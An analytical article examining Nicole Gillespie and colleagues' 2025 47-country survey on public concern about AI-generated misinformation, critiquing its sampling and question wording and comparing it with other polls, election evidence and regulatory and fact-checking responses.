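# Nicole Gillespie's findings on public concern about AI-generated misinformation

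## What was the 2025 study, and what did it ask about AI-generated misinformation?

Nicole Gillespie is a professor of management at the University of Melbourne, where she holds the Chair in Trust at Melbourne Business School. In April 2025 she and four co-authors published *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey et al., 2025), a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. Most of the questions concern whether people trust AI and how they use it, at work and elsewhere. A few concern misinformation.

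Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. A person who forwards a fake photograph in good faith is spreading misinformation but not disinformation. AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading text, images, audio or video made with AI. It includes deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a person's face, voice or actions.

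The remedies in the survey include fact-checking and labelling. Fact-checking means comparing published claims with the evidence and telling readers the result. Labelling is any method that lets people tell that content is AI-generated, such as a visible notice or a watermark (a signal embedded in the content). A label doesn't show whether the content is true. An AI-written summary can be accurate, and an old photograph with a false caption can mislead people without any use of AI.

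### Gillespie and the survey series

Gillespie trained as an organisational psychologist and studied organisations before she turned to AI. Her research, according to Melbourne Business School's *Nicole Gillespie*, deals with how trust develops and how organisations repair it after a failure. The survey follows from that interest. It treats trust as "a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system", for instance by relying on its output or giving it personal data, and most of the analysis concerns why some people are more willing than others. The survey includes misinformation as one of the things that might make people wary.

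The 2025 study is the fourth in a series. The first, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020), surveyed 2,575 Australians in June and July 2020. Its list of twelve challenges posed by AI included "fake online content", which 70 per cent of respondents thought likely to affect large numbers of Australians within ten years. That was the highest figure for any challenge on the list, one point above surveillance and data privacy. This concern predated ChatGPT's release by more than two years. A second survey covered five countries in 2021, and a third covered 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

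The researchers drew a new sample each time, so the series can show broad shifts in opinion but not how individuals' views changed. The indicators that Gillespie and colleagues track from 2022 to 2024 include worry about AI and overall concern about its risks, but none of the 2025 statements about misinformation. Responses to those statements therefore show opinion at only one point in time.

KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, has been a partner throughout. The University of Queensland's *Professor Nicole Gillespie* lists her earlier post as the KPMG Chair in Organizational Trust. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, acknowledges an Australian Government grant and funding attached to that chair for the 17-country survey. When she moved to Melbourne, the University of Melbourne announced in *Meet our new Chair of Trust, Nicole Gillespie* that she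 would lead a research programme with KPMG Australia.

KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne paid for the 2025 study. Its advisory group had 18 members. At least three of them (James Mabbott, Sam Gloede and David Rowlands) were KPMG staff, and two more had been listed as KPMG advisers on the 2020 survey. Gloede's title, "Global Trusted AI Transformation Leader", suggests that the firm has a commercial interest in the subject. Gillespie and colleagues state, both in the study and in the university's repository, that they took feedback from the group at various stages but conducted and reported the research independently. They do not say what feedback the advisers gave or whether it changed any of the questions.

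### Who answered

The survey ran online from November 2024 to mid-January 2025, with between 1,001 and 1,098 people taking part in each country. Dynata, a company that supplies standing panels of people who have agreed to take surveys, provided the respondents. The researchers matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, aiming to come within 5 per cent. This matching doesn't make panel members typical in other ways, and the survey left out people who are not online, which matters somewhat because several questions are about online content.

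Professional translators translated the English questionnaire into each country's main language or languages, and different translators then translated it back into English. This back-translation exposes questions whose meaning has changed. Before the launch, the team ran two pilots, with 751 and 793 people, all in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia.

The team also screened out careless respondents, including people who finished implausibly fast. The survey had attention checks at two points, and the team removed anyone who failed both, or who failed one and showed another sign of not reading, such as repeating the same answer across items or typing nonsense in the open questions.

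The researchers had trouble reaching people over 65 in China, Egypt, Greece, Israel, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovenia and Türkiye. The shortfall was largest in Slovenia, where over-65s should have made up 27 per cent of the sample but made up only 11 per cent. In the other seven countries, the share of older people was between 54 and 63 per cent of what it should have been. Gillespie and colleagues call this under-representation "slight" on the business school's website, which understates it. Costa Rica is not on this list, but only 1 per cent of its respondents were 65 or over.

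The samples from emerging economies also contain too many university graduates. (The study uses the International Monetary Fund's classification, under which 17 of the 47 countries are emerging and the rest advanced.) In India 87 per cent of respondents had a degree, and in Egypt 82 per cent. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the population. In the study, graduates used AI more and felt they knew more about it, so these samples probably lean towards people who are comfortable with the technology.

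Gillespie and colleagues checked whether age and education could explain the differences they found between countries, and report that the pattern on their key indicators held when they controlled for both. This makes the comparisons between countries more credible, but it does not correct the percentages themselves, which still describe the people who answered.

The study's pooled figures also give each country equal weight, whatever its population. Each country supplied about a thousand respondents, so Estonia counts for as much as India. Another question, on regular AI use, can be used to check this. In the 17 emerging economies 80 per cent of people use AI regularly, compared with 58 per cent in the 30 advanced ones, and averaging over the 47 countries gives the published overall figure of 66 per cent. Most of the world's population lives in emerging economies, so weighting by population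 would raise that figure. The weighting makes little difference on questions where the two groups of countries agree.

### Where misinformation comes up

AI-generated misinformation came up in two places in the survey. One was a list of 13 possible negative outcomes of AI, which included "misinformation or disinformation" along with outcomes such as job loss, cybersecurity risks and environmental impact. Respondents rated their concern about each outcome on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "to a very large extent".

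The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to answer questions about one of four uses of AI: generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request; healthcare AI, which helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment; human resources AI, which helps managers decide on hiring and promotion; or AI systems in general. Respondents read a short description of their assigned use before answering. Each group had about 12,000 people, roughly a quarter of the sample.

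Random assignment is a sound way to compare attitudes to different uses of AI, because the four groups should differ only in the use they read about. But it complicates the misinformation results, because only the generative AI group rated the technology people normally associate with deepfakes or fake news. Another quarter of respondents rated misinformation as a possible result of software that sorts job applicants. The published figure pools all four groups, so it measures concern about misinformation from several kinds of AI.

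A follow-up question asked whether people had personally experienced or observed each outcome. It went only to those who reported some experience with their assigned use: 59 per cent of the group asked about AI in general, 50 per cent for generative AI, 21 per cent for human resources AI and 18 per cent for healthcare AI. With groups of equal size, that comes to about 37 per cent of the full sample. Percentages for "experienced" harm are shares of this subset, who had more contact with AI than the rest.

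The other place was a set of six statements about misinformation itself, with which people could agree or disagree. In the published wording they have no slot for an assigned use, so it appears that everyone judged the same six. Three describe the respondent's own situation:

- I find it hard to trust information online, because I can't tell whether it is real or AI-generated.
- I am concerned that AI-generated content or bots are manipulating elections.
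- I am confident that I can identify AI-generated misinformation.

The other three propose something to be done:

- There should be laws to stop AI-generated misinformation from spreading.
- News and social media companies should have stronger fact-checking to combat it.
- News and social media companies need to make sure that people can detect AI-generated content, whether text, images, audio or video.

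The statement about trusting online information combines a difficulty with a cause, so someone who distrusts the internet because of partisan websites or human lying has no obvious way to answer it. It also contrasts "real" with "AI-generated", although AI-generated content can be accurate. The elections statement measures concern, and a person can be concerned about something without having seen it happen or thinking it likely. Agreeing with the statement about spotting misinformation signals confidence, while agreeing with the other two signals unease, so the three percentages cannot simply be averaged into a level of worry.

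The remedy statement on detection does not specify a technique. Respondents judged the goal of being able to tell whether content is AI-generated, and Gillespie and colleagues mention watermarking as an example when they discuss the answers. The statements mention publishers and platforms, but none covers what developers of AI systems should do, though a watermark usually has to be added when the content is made.

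It is also unclear what respondents took "misinformation" to mean. The researchers gave them a definition of AI, adapted from one by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and a description of the AI use they were assigned. The researchers' account of the method reproduces both but contains no definition of misinformation. Their discussion of the list of harms gives deepfakes and the use of AI to spread false or misleading information as examples, but doesn't indicate whether respondents saw these. One person may have thought of a forged video of a politician and another of a chatbot that got a date wrong. The list had separate items for "inaccurate outcomes" and "manipulation or harmful use", which may have led some people to interpret misinformation more narrowly there, but the six statements offered no such contrast. Because the list combines misinformation and disinformation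 in one item, the answers to it don't distinguish concern about honest error from concern about deceit.

### How answers became percentages

For each of the six statements, the study gives only the percentage of people who chose "somewhat agree", "agree" or "strongly agree". It doesn't break down the remaining answers, so readers can't tell how many people disagreed and how many were neutral. For the list of harms, the study gives a figure for "moderate to high" concern, which includes everyone who answered "to a moderate extent" or above.

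These are common conventions, and the authors print them beside their charts. They do have a large effect on the headline. Take an invented sample of 100 people responding to one statement:

| Answer | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 15 | 15 |
| Agree | 20 | 35 |
| Somewhat agree | 30 | 65 |
| Neutral | 15 | 80 |
| Somewhat disagree | 10 | 90 |
| Disagree | 6 | 96 |
| Strongly disagree | 4 | 100 |

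Under the study's rule, the headline figure is 65 per cent agreement. If only "agree" and "strongly agree" counted, it would be 35 per cent, and a newspaper could report that only a third of people hold the view. If only "strongly agree" counted, it would be 15 per cent. All three figures correctly describe the same answers. The combined figure also doesn't show how strongly people agree. In a sample of 100 where 50 people strongly agreed, 10 agreed and 5 somewhat agreed, it would still be 65 per cent, though agreement would be much stronger.

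When asked in the same study how far they accept the use of AI, 39 per cent of people gave a moderate answer and 33 per cent a high one. Gillespie and colleagues combine these groups in their headline figure of 72 per cent who accept AI. If they had counted only the high answers, the figure would have been 33 per cent. They do not publish this split for the misinformation statements.

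## How worried are people, and does the evidence support the worry?

In the 47 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, 82 per cent of respondents said they were at least moderately concerned about misinformation or disinformation from AI. Seventy per cent agreed that they find online information hard to trust because they can't tell whether it is real or AI-generated, and 64 per cent agreed that they are concerned about AI-generated content or bots manipulating elections. Forty-seven per cent felt confident that they could identify AI-generated misinformation.

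Concern about misinformation, at 82 per cent, was only slightly higher than the overall figure of 79 per cent for the 13 AI risks. Cybersecurity ranked first at 85 per cent, followed by the loss of human interaction at 83. Misinformation tied for third with deskilling and the loss of privacy or intellectual property, and bias ranked last at 68 per cent.

Gillespie and colleagues measured concern on a five-point scale, where 3 means "to a moderate extent" and 4 means "to a large extent". For all the risks together, the national average was between 3.1 and 3.8 in every country except France, where it was 4.0. They do not give an average for misinformation alone, but it is probably similar, since the percentages are so close. Most people seem to be moderately to largely concerned.

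Seventy per cent of respondents agreed that they can't tell what is AI-generated, and 47 per cent agreed that they can identify AI-generated misinformation. At least 17 per cent must therefore have agreed with both statements, which seem to conflict. Some may have meant that they can spot a false story without knowing how it was made. Others probably agreed only "somewhat" with each. The researchers did not test anyone's skill, and there is reason to doubt the self-assessments, because 47 per cent of respondents did not know that social media platforms use AI.

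### Differences between countries

Melbourne Business School's *Country Insights* profiles each country in two pages. The profiles of Australia, New Zealand, India and Nigeria give the answers on trust and elections, but not the share of people who feel able to spot AI-generated misinformation or the share concerned about misinformation in general.

| Country | Hard to trust online information (%) | Concerned about elections (%) | Source |
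|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 77 | 57 | Gillespie and colleagues |
| New Zealand | 75 | 51 | Gillespie and colleagues |
| India | 71 | 64 | Gillespie and colleagues |
| Nigeria | 61 | 49 | Gillespie and colleagues |
| All 47 countries | 70 | 64 | Gillespie and colleagues |

In the United States, 52 per cent of respondents worried about AI content manipulating elections, according to TechRepublic's *State of AI in America*, although the fieldwork began in the month of a presidential election. The Canadian edition of the study, by Gillespie and colleagues, reports that 83 per cent were concerned about misinformation and disinformation but gives no figure for elections.

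None of these five election figures is above the 47-country average, so the highest levels of concern must be in other countries. Australians and New Zealanders are more likely than average to find online information hard to trust, but less likely to be concerned about elections. People can also view AI favourably and still doubt what they read. In India 76 per cent are willing to trust AI systems, compared with 36 per cent in Australia, but the two countries differ by only six points on trusting online information.

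### What the 82 and 52 per cent measure

Only a quarter of the sample rated misinformation with generative AI in mind, and Gillespie and colleagues do not publish separate results for the four groups. One might expect generative AI to cause the most concern. If 90 per cent of the generative AI group were concerned, the other three groups would average about 79 per cent, and the published figure of 82 per cent would understate concern about the technology behind deepfakes.

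The groups may have differed less than that. Gillespie and colleagues report only those differences between uses of AI that exceed a certain size. They report some for benefits (people more often saw AI increase fairness in hiring and healthcare, for example) but none for misinformation. If people were about as worried about false information from a diagnostic tool as from an image generator, many of them were probably expressing unease about AI as a whole.

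The second figure, 52 per cent, is the share of people answering the follow-up question who had "personally experienced or observed" misinformation or disinformation from AI. Only people with experience of their assigned use of AI were asked, about 37 per cent of the sample, so the figure represents roughly 19 per cent of everyone surveyed. Misinformation or disinformation ranked third on this measure, behind the loss of human interaction (55 per cent) and inaccurate outcomes (54), and well ahead of cybersecurity (44).

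About one respondent in five (19 per cent) reported AI misinformation, though the chart could easily be misread as showing one in two. The true share who have come across it could well be higher. Someone assigned to hiring software who had never dealt with any was not asked the question, even if she had seen a dozen deepfakes that week. In the groups for generative AI and AI in general, about 55 per cent were asked. If they reported misinformation at the same rate of 52 per cent, that would be 28 per cent of everyone in those groups.

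The restriction also affects comparisons between countries. About 47 per cent of people in emerging economies had the relevant experience, compared with 32 per cent in advanced ones. Among those people, Gillespie and colleagues describe overall experience of AI's negative outcomes as similar in the two groups, at 46 and 40 per cent. As shares of everyone surveyed, the figures are roughly 22 and 13 per cent.

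Self-reports also miss the fakes that succeed, because people who have been fooled don't know it. Some people may also count seeing a news item about a deepfake as having observed one. Any repeat of the survey would reach more people with experience of using AI. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of AI systems rose from 18 to 34 per cent in a year across the six countries it covers.

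### Two claims in one statement

The statement about trusting online information combines a difficulty with a cause, so the 70 per cent may include both long-standing sceptics of the internet and people who can't recognise an AI-generated picture but happily rely on two or three news sites. The proportion of each is unknown.

The elections statement assumes that manipulation is happening, so the 64 per cent who agreed presumably includes both people who believe this and people who only fear it. It is just as hard to tell why people did not agree. In Nigeria, about half of respondents did not, and they may have thought that nobody was manipulating elections with AI, or that the manipulation made little difference, or they may have had no view. The statement also combines AI-generated content with bots, which are automated accounts that spread political messages long before generative AI existed.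 Someone worried about fake accounts in general therefore had good reason to agree.

Separate questions would have avoided the problem: how often people think this happens, and how much it concerns them.

### What other surveys found

An Australian survey comes closer to that. In *Artificial Intelligence, False Information, and Electoral Integrity Perceptions*, Biddle, Chernykh and colleagues (2025) used a panel run by the Australian National University to study the federal election of 3 May 2025. They surveyed 3,608 people in late March and early April and 3,720 just after the vote. Of these, 2,361 answered both times. The results were weighted to match the population.

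Before the election, Biddle and colleagues asked whether generative AI "can make things better, worse or about the same" for six aspects of Australian life. The fairness of elections had the most negative result: 43.9 per cent said worse, 45.6 per cent about the same and 10.5 per cent better. Respondents had first been told that some people might worry about the risks of generative AI, which could have nudged answers towards "worse". Even so, 43.9 per cent is well below the 57 per cent of Australians who agreed with Gillespie's statement about elections. The questions differ, and one likely reason for the gap is that Biddle and colleagues offered "about the same" as an answer.

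They also asked how concerned people were about seven threats that generative AI might pose to democracy. Spreading misinformation ranked highest, with 45.1 per cent very concerned and 38.9 per cent somewhat concerned. The total of 84 per cent is close to Gillespie's global figure of 82 per cent, but nearly half of those people were only "somewhat" concerned, and the 2025 study does not publish that split. Fewer people, 33.9 per cent, were very concerned about AI manipulating voters, so Australians seem surer that AI will spread falsehoods than that the falsehoods will sway voters.

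People who knew more about AI were more worried. Of those who had heard a lot about it, 48.5 per cent expected it to make elections less fair, compared with about 42 per cent of everyone else. (One passage in the paper reverses this gap, but the paper's statistical models and overall figure both show more worry among the better informed.) The better informed were also more likely to be very concerned about misinformation, at 51.0 per cent compared with 42.4 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that people are worried only because AI is unfamiliar, especially since the better informed were also more likely to feel excited about AI in general. It doesn't show that the worry is accurate, because much of what people hear about AI and elections is warnings.

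Surveys in other countries also get lower figures when people can choose a hopeful answer. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker*, published in August 2025, found that 44 per cent of respondents in the United States thought AI would increase misinformation and disinformation, while a third thought AI would reduce them. Gillespie's 2025 study did not offer the second option. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and according to Agency Reporter, 49 per cent of respondents in India expected disinformation to get worse.

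In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were more excited. Mixed feelings are thus the most common answer when a survey allows them. Together, these surveys confirm that concern is widespread, but they suggest that the share of the public with firmly negative expectations is closer to half than to four-fifths.

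### Do AI falsehoods circulate?

Generative AI is being used in elections, though nobody has a good count of how often. In *Future-proofing elections against deepfake disinformation*, CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, reports that eight countries had ten or more recorded incidents, from 10 in France to 30 in India and the United States. A fifth of the countries covered had none on record. In 46 per cent of cases, nobody could identify the original source.

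These numbers depend heavily on how closely each election was watched. CIVICUS suggests that some countries have few incidents on record because journalists covered their elections less or because fewer people are online. A clip also counts as one incident whether it reached a few hundred people or millions. Public worry does not follow the counts closely. India and the United States have the same number of incidents, but 64 per cent of Indians and 52 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI manipulating elections.

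The record from Australia's 2025 election is similarly partial. Biddle and colleagues report that the electoral commission's public register of disinformation about the voting process contained nine items for that campaign, including a story about six million missing ballots and a video that supposedly showed an official rubbing out pencilled votes. The register does not cover falsehoods about candidates and parties. After the vote, 47.3 per cent of Australians said that such falsehoods had circulated online often or very often. The survey question did not mention AI, and neither the register nor the survey shows how many of the falsehoods were made with AI.

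### Do they change votes?

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that fears about generative AI and elections go well beyond the evidence. They review the national elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half of the world's population could vote, and conclude that AI mattered much less than older influences, above all politicians' willingness to lie and break norms.

Simon and Altay start from how hard it is to persuade voters by any means. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 election cycle in the United States, but the research they review finds that political advertising has very small effects. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. When researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram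 feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Most voters formed their loyalties long before the campaign, and they filter what they see accordingly. A forged video also has to compete for attention with everything else online. Simon and Altay reason that if professional campaigns with huge budgets barely move people, making persuasive material cheaper to produce is unlikely to move them much more.

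This is a strong argument about mass messages, but it has limits. Most of the experiments Simon and Altay cite took place in the United States, where party loyalties are unusually firm, and they restrict their own claim to broadly democratic systems. An average effect close to zero also doesn't rule out small effects. An eight-month online campaign aimed at two million voters changed turnout slightly, and that can be enough to decide a close race. Their paper appeared in July 2025, before the US midterms of November 2026 and the AI models that people now use.

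The evidence that most challenges Simon and Altay comes from experiments by Costello and colleagues with 3,996 participants, in which conversations with chatbots raised people's belief in conspiracy theories. A person talking with a chatbot is already paying attention, and the chatbot can answer that person's particular objections, which an advert can't. Two obstacles Simon and Altay describe, reaching people and holding their interest, therefore matter much less.

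It remains uncertain how much false beliefs affect votes. Simon and Altay cite studies in which fact-checks reliably corrected people's false beliefs but hardly changed how they felt about a candidate or intended to vote. If corrections have so little effect on votes, false beliefs picked up from a chatbot may also have little effect. But a conspiracy theory that leads someone to stop voting or to reject a result could do damage without changing which candidate they prefer.

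Case studies of Namibia, Ecuador, Singapore and Germany by CIVICUS (2025) suggest that the effect of deepfakes depends less on technical sophistication than on media freedom, trust in electoral institutions and the strength of civil society. In Namibia, people used "cheapfakes", crude edits that need little or no AI, to question Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah's fitness to be president because she is a woman. In Ecuador, AI-generated content was one part of a wider information war amid violence and corruption. These case studies can't isolate the effect of a single video on the vote, but they give a reason to doubt that a null result from American advertising would hold everywhere.

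### Does the fear itself lower trust?

False content could do harm even if it never changed a vote, by making people doubt what is true. Simon and Altay add that alarm about AI could have the same effect, and that warnings about its power over elections may reduce trust in democracy and satisfaction with it. Either could explain why 70 per cent of respondents find online information hard to trust, since they were not asked whether their doubt came from fakes they had seen or warnings they had heard.

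In Australia, Biddle and colleagues found that people who worried about AI, or who thought false information had been common in the campaign, were less satisfied with democracy and had less confidence in the federal government. The data don't show the direction of this connection. Worry may have lowered their confidence, but it is just as possible that people who already distrusted the government expected the worst of the campaign too. Respondents who thought politicians in the government were corrupt saw more false information than others did, and so did people who had voted for parties other than Labor, which won.

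People who saw a lot of false information were much more likely to believe that candidates had misused personal data and that foreign groups had influenced the result. But they were no more likely than others to doubt that officials had been fair or that the votes had been counted fairly, and 77.9 per cent of Australians thought votes were often or very often counted fairly.

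## What do people want done about it, and how firm is that support?

In the 2025 study, 88 per cent of respondents agreed that there should be laws to prevent AI-generated misinformation from spreading. Eighty-six per cent agreed that news and social media companies should have stronger fact-checking, and the same share agreed that these companies need to make sure people can detect AI-generated content. All three figures include people who only "somewhat" agreed.

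Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, give a single figure of 87 per cent for people who want laws and also expect companies to provide fact-checking and means of detection. That figure is almost certainly the mean of three separate answers (88, 86 and 86 per cent, which average 86.7), rather than the share who agreed with all three statements. That share can't be above 86 per cent, and could be as low as 60 per cent if the people who didn't agree were different for each statement. It is probably nearer the top of that range, since someone who wants one remedy is likely to want the others.

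### Misinformation laws and AI regulation in general

Fewer people want regulation of AI in general. Gillespie and colleagues report that 70 per cent think regulation is needed, 17 per cent think it is not, and 13 per cent are unsure. Support ranges from 48 per cent in India to 86 per cent in Finland. In the 17 countries the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, support was 71 per cent each time.

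Forty-three per cent of respondents think the current rules are adequate, ranging from 23 per cent in New Zealand to 73 per cent in India. This figure combines answers to four statements, on regulation, existing law, governance processes, and whether the safeguards are enough to make the respondent comfortable.

Most respondents (83 per cent) knew of no law, regulation or policy that applies to AI in their country. Since only 17 per cent knew of one and 43 per cent thought the rules adequate, at least 26 per cent must have approved of rules without knowing of any. Many of the dissatisfied did not know of any either. People in the European Union were no more aware of regulation than people in other advanced economies, even though the EU had already passed its AI Act. The Act's first obligations, however, took effect only in February 2025, after the fieldwork. Some of the 88 per cent may therefore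 have been asking for laws that their country already had.

Gillespie and colleagues don't explain why support is 18 points higher for misinformation laws than for AI regulation. The wording probably accounts for much of the gap, because "misinformation" means something bad that few people will defend, whereas two-thirds of respondents use AI regularly. A law against misinformation also seems to restrict other people, while AI regulation might restrict a tool the respondent likes. For example, only 54 per cent of high earners, who use AI most, think regulation is needed, compared with 72 to 75 per cent of people on middle and low incomes.

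There are two more technical reasons. The regulation question asked about the use of AI each respondent had been assigned, so a quarter of the sample was judging medical software and another quarter was judging hiring software. Also, someone who thinks existing law is sufficient can agree that there "should be laws" against misinformation but has reason to deny that more regulation is "needed".

### What the statements leave out

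None of the three remedy statements includes a downside. The statement about laws doesn't specify what the penalty would be, who would decide what is false, or whether the person who made a fake, the people who shared it or the platform that carried it would be penalized. Respondents could agree with it whether they had in mind a narrow ban on forged videos of candidates in the week before a vote or a regulator with power over everything on social media.

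All three statements also favour action, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, raises the total. There are signs of it elsewhere in the study. Respondents considered five ways of regulating AI, and between 64 and 76 per cent agreed with each. Sixty-five per cent wanted regulation by the industry that makes or uses AI, and 64 per cent wanted a dedicated independent regulator, so at least 29 per cent wanted both. Someone can hold both views, but many people seem to have been approving of regulation in general rather than choosing a form of it.

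Still, respondents did not agree with everything. Only 47 per cent said they could identify AI-generated misinformation. Only 20 per cent of people in advanced economies said there is too much regulation of AI, compared with 38 per cent in emerging economies. In the United Arab Emirates a majority said there is too much, even though 57 per cent there also said regulation is needed. Acquiescence may have added some points to the 88 per cent, probably more in some countries than in others, but it can't have produced most of it.

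### When the question includes a price

Support is much lower in surveys that mention free speech. Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025) covers 5,123 American adults surveyed that February and March. Fifty-one per cent wanted the government to act against online falsehoods, even at some cost to freedom of information, down from 55 per cent in 2023. Sixty per cent wanted technology companies to do the same, down from 65 per cent.

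The gap between 88 and 51 per cent may not be due only to the trade-off, because Pew asked about all false information, not just the kind made with AI, and surveyed only Americans. The changes within Pew's own results are more informative. Democrats' support for government restrictions fell from 70 per cent in 2023 to 58 per cent in 2025, while Republicans' rose from 39 to 43. Across four surveys since 2018, Democrats' support was highest under Joe Biden and lowest under Donald Trump. People evidently consider who would use the power, which the statement in the 2025 study didn't specify. Forty per cent of respondents in that study had low confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest, and some of them would presumably hesitate to let it decide what is true.

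In May 2025, the polling company Morning Consult interviewed 2,005 registered American voters specifically about AI and politics for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech campaign group. According to FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025), 47 per cent put protecting free speech in politics first, even if some deceptive content slipped through, and 37 per cent put stopping deceptive content first. The wording helped the free-speech side a little, since letting "some" deceptive content through sounds like a minor drawback. Yet 60 per cent of voters thought that sharing AI-generated content did more harm to elections than government regulation of it would.

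In the same poll, 81 per cent were concerned that officials would abuse rules on election-related AI content to suppress criticism. The question mentioned a danger without any opposing consideration, and it drew nearly as much agreement as the statement about laws in Gillespie's study. FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) reports a later poll in which 72 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and 72 per cent about government regulation of it. Campaigners on either side could cite one of these figures and omit the other.

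Support for free speech is similarly soft. In Good Authority's *what we learned about free speech in 2025*, one researcher recalls that 74 per cent of American respondents called free speech a core value that should come first, but they became more willing to see posts moderated when they considered specific threatening examples. The libertarian magazine Reason reports a survey by the think tank The Future of Free Speech in which 53 per cent of Americans supported government regulation of AI-generated speech and only 21.5 per cent would tolerate deepfakes of politicians.

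### Who should decide

Respondents in Gillespie's study could support both laws and action by companies, so the two were almost equally popular. The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* describes a 2024 survey that asked people to choose between the two. In all eight countries, between 51 and 70 per cent said that social media, video, messaging and search companies should have more responsibility than the government for deciding what content to allow. But for generative AI companies, 50 per cent in the United Kingdom wanted the government to have more responsibility, and slightly more people in the United States and Germany preferred the government than preferred the companies.

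Even so, clear majorities in every country said platforms should be held responsible for showing false information that users post, including nearly two-thirds in the United States and Germany, where people were more reluctant. In many places, holding platforms responsible would require a law. Many people seem to want the companies to make the decisions and be accountable for the results.

Opinion splits almost evenly when people are given a third option. The Technical University of Munich's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025) covers about 13,500 people in ten countries. Asked who should bear the main responsibility for a safe environment on social media, 35 per cent chose platforms, 31 per cent individual citizens and 30 per cent governments. The share choosing governments was 37 per cent in Germany and France but 14 per cent in Slovakia.

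The Munich survey also gives the best reason to think that support for action is real. Respondents placed themselves on a scale between a platform with unlimited free expression and one free of hate and misinformation, and in all ten countries the majority leaned towards the second. The question made the trade-off explicit and its wording did not encourage agreement, but it combined misinformation with hate, and hate may bother people more. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to study reactions to a hateful post. In every country, people who valued preventing harm over free speech were more likely to want the post removed or the account suspended. Opinions about moderation therefore seem to depend on fairly stable values as well as on how a question is worded.

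Support starts at 88 per cent, so it would have to fall 38 points to reach half. Pew's 51 per cent comes from the United States, where Theocharis and colleagues found the least support for moderation. In most countries, a majority would therefore probably still support some kind of restriction if told the drawbacks. Support would no longer be nearly unanimous, though, and in the United States even a majority for restricting political speech is doubtful.

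### Laws

Legislators have taken quite different approaches to misinformation. The EU's AI Act mostly requires disclosure. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it as one, with lighter duties for art and satire. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. They do not make falsehood illegal, so a misleading deepfake can comply if it is properly labelled. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which, as Theocharis and colleagues note, include disinformation. FIRE attributes a similar duty to the AI Act and objects that it is so vague that companies could remove lawful material, such as deepfakes that criticise politicians, as a precaution.

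The Australian government tried to regulate misinformation more directly, with a bill that would have let the media regulator enforce standards for how platforms handle misinformation and disinformation and fine companies heavily if they failed to comply. Opponents said it would restrict legitimate speech. The government withdrew the bill in November 2024, the month fieldwork for Gillespie's study began, because it lacked the votes in the Senate. Party politics had a lot to do with the bill's failure, but the failure also shows that a popular idea can meet opposition once a bill defines misinformation, names a regulator and sets penalties.

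In the United States, the Constitution and federal law limit what such legislation can do. FIRE counts at least 40 states that introduced bills on deepfakes in 2024, and more than 50 bills that had become law. But American law protects much false speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. One would have made large platforms block or label deceptive election content, which the judge held conflicted with Section 230. The other banned people from distributing such content, which he held violated the First Amendment. Americans who agree that there should be laws to stop AI-generated misinformation may be asking for laws their courts won't allow, at least in the form California tried.

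Specialists are less united than the public about whether laws would work. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) is a survey of 54 specialists, who answered between July 2025 and March 2026. Thirty per cent picked government regulation as the most effective remedy, more than picked any other, but 15 per cent picked it as the least effective. Media literacy, which Gillespie's six statements did not cover, divided them more evenly, with 26 per cent picking it as the most effective and 24 per cent as the least. The survey drew few responses from its 454 invitations, so each percentage point represents about half a person, and the result is best read as a sign of disagreement about priorities.

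### Fact-checking

On 7 January 2025, about a week before the fieldwork for Gillespie's study ended, Meta announced that it would stop paying independent organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram in the United States. Gillespie and colleagues point out that such cuts go against public expectations. Most respondents had probably answered by then, so the 86 per cent figure does not reflect a reaction to the decision.

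Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, a system that X already used. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under a post only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings find it helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to control the notes, but it also means that notes often come late and that a false claim on a divisive subject may never get one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the time that the company would also rely more on users to report some kinds of violation.

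Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on whether such notes work. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, they followed about 40,000 posts on X for which volunteers had proposed notes, and estimated how the posts would have spread without them. Once a note was attached, reposts fell by 46 per cent on average. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

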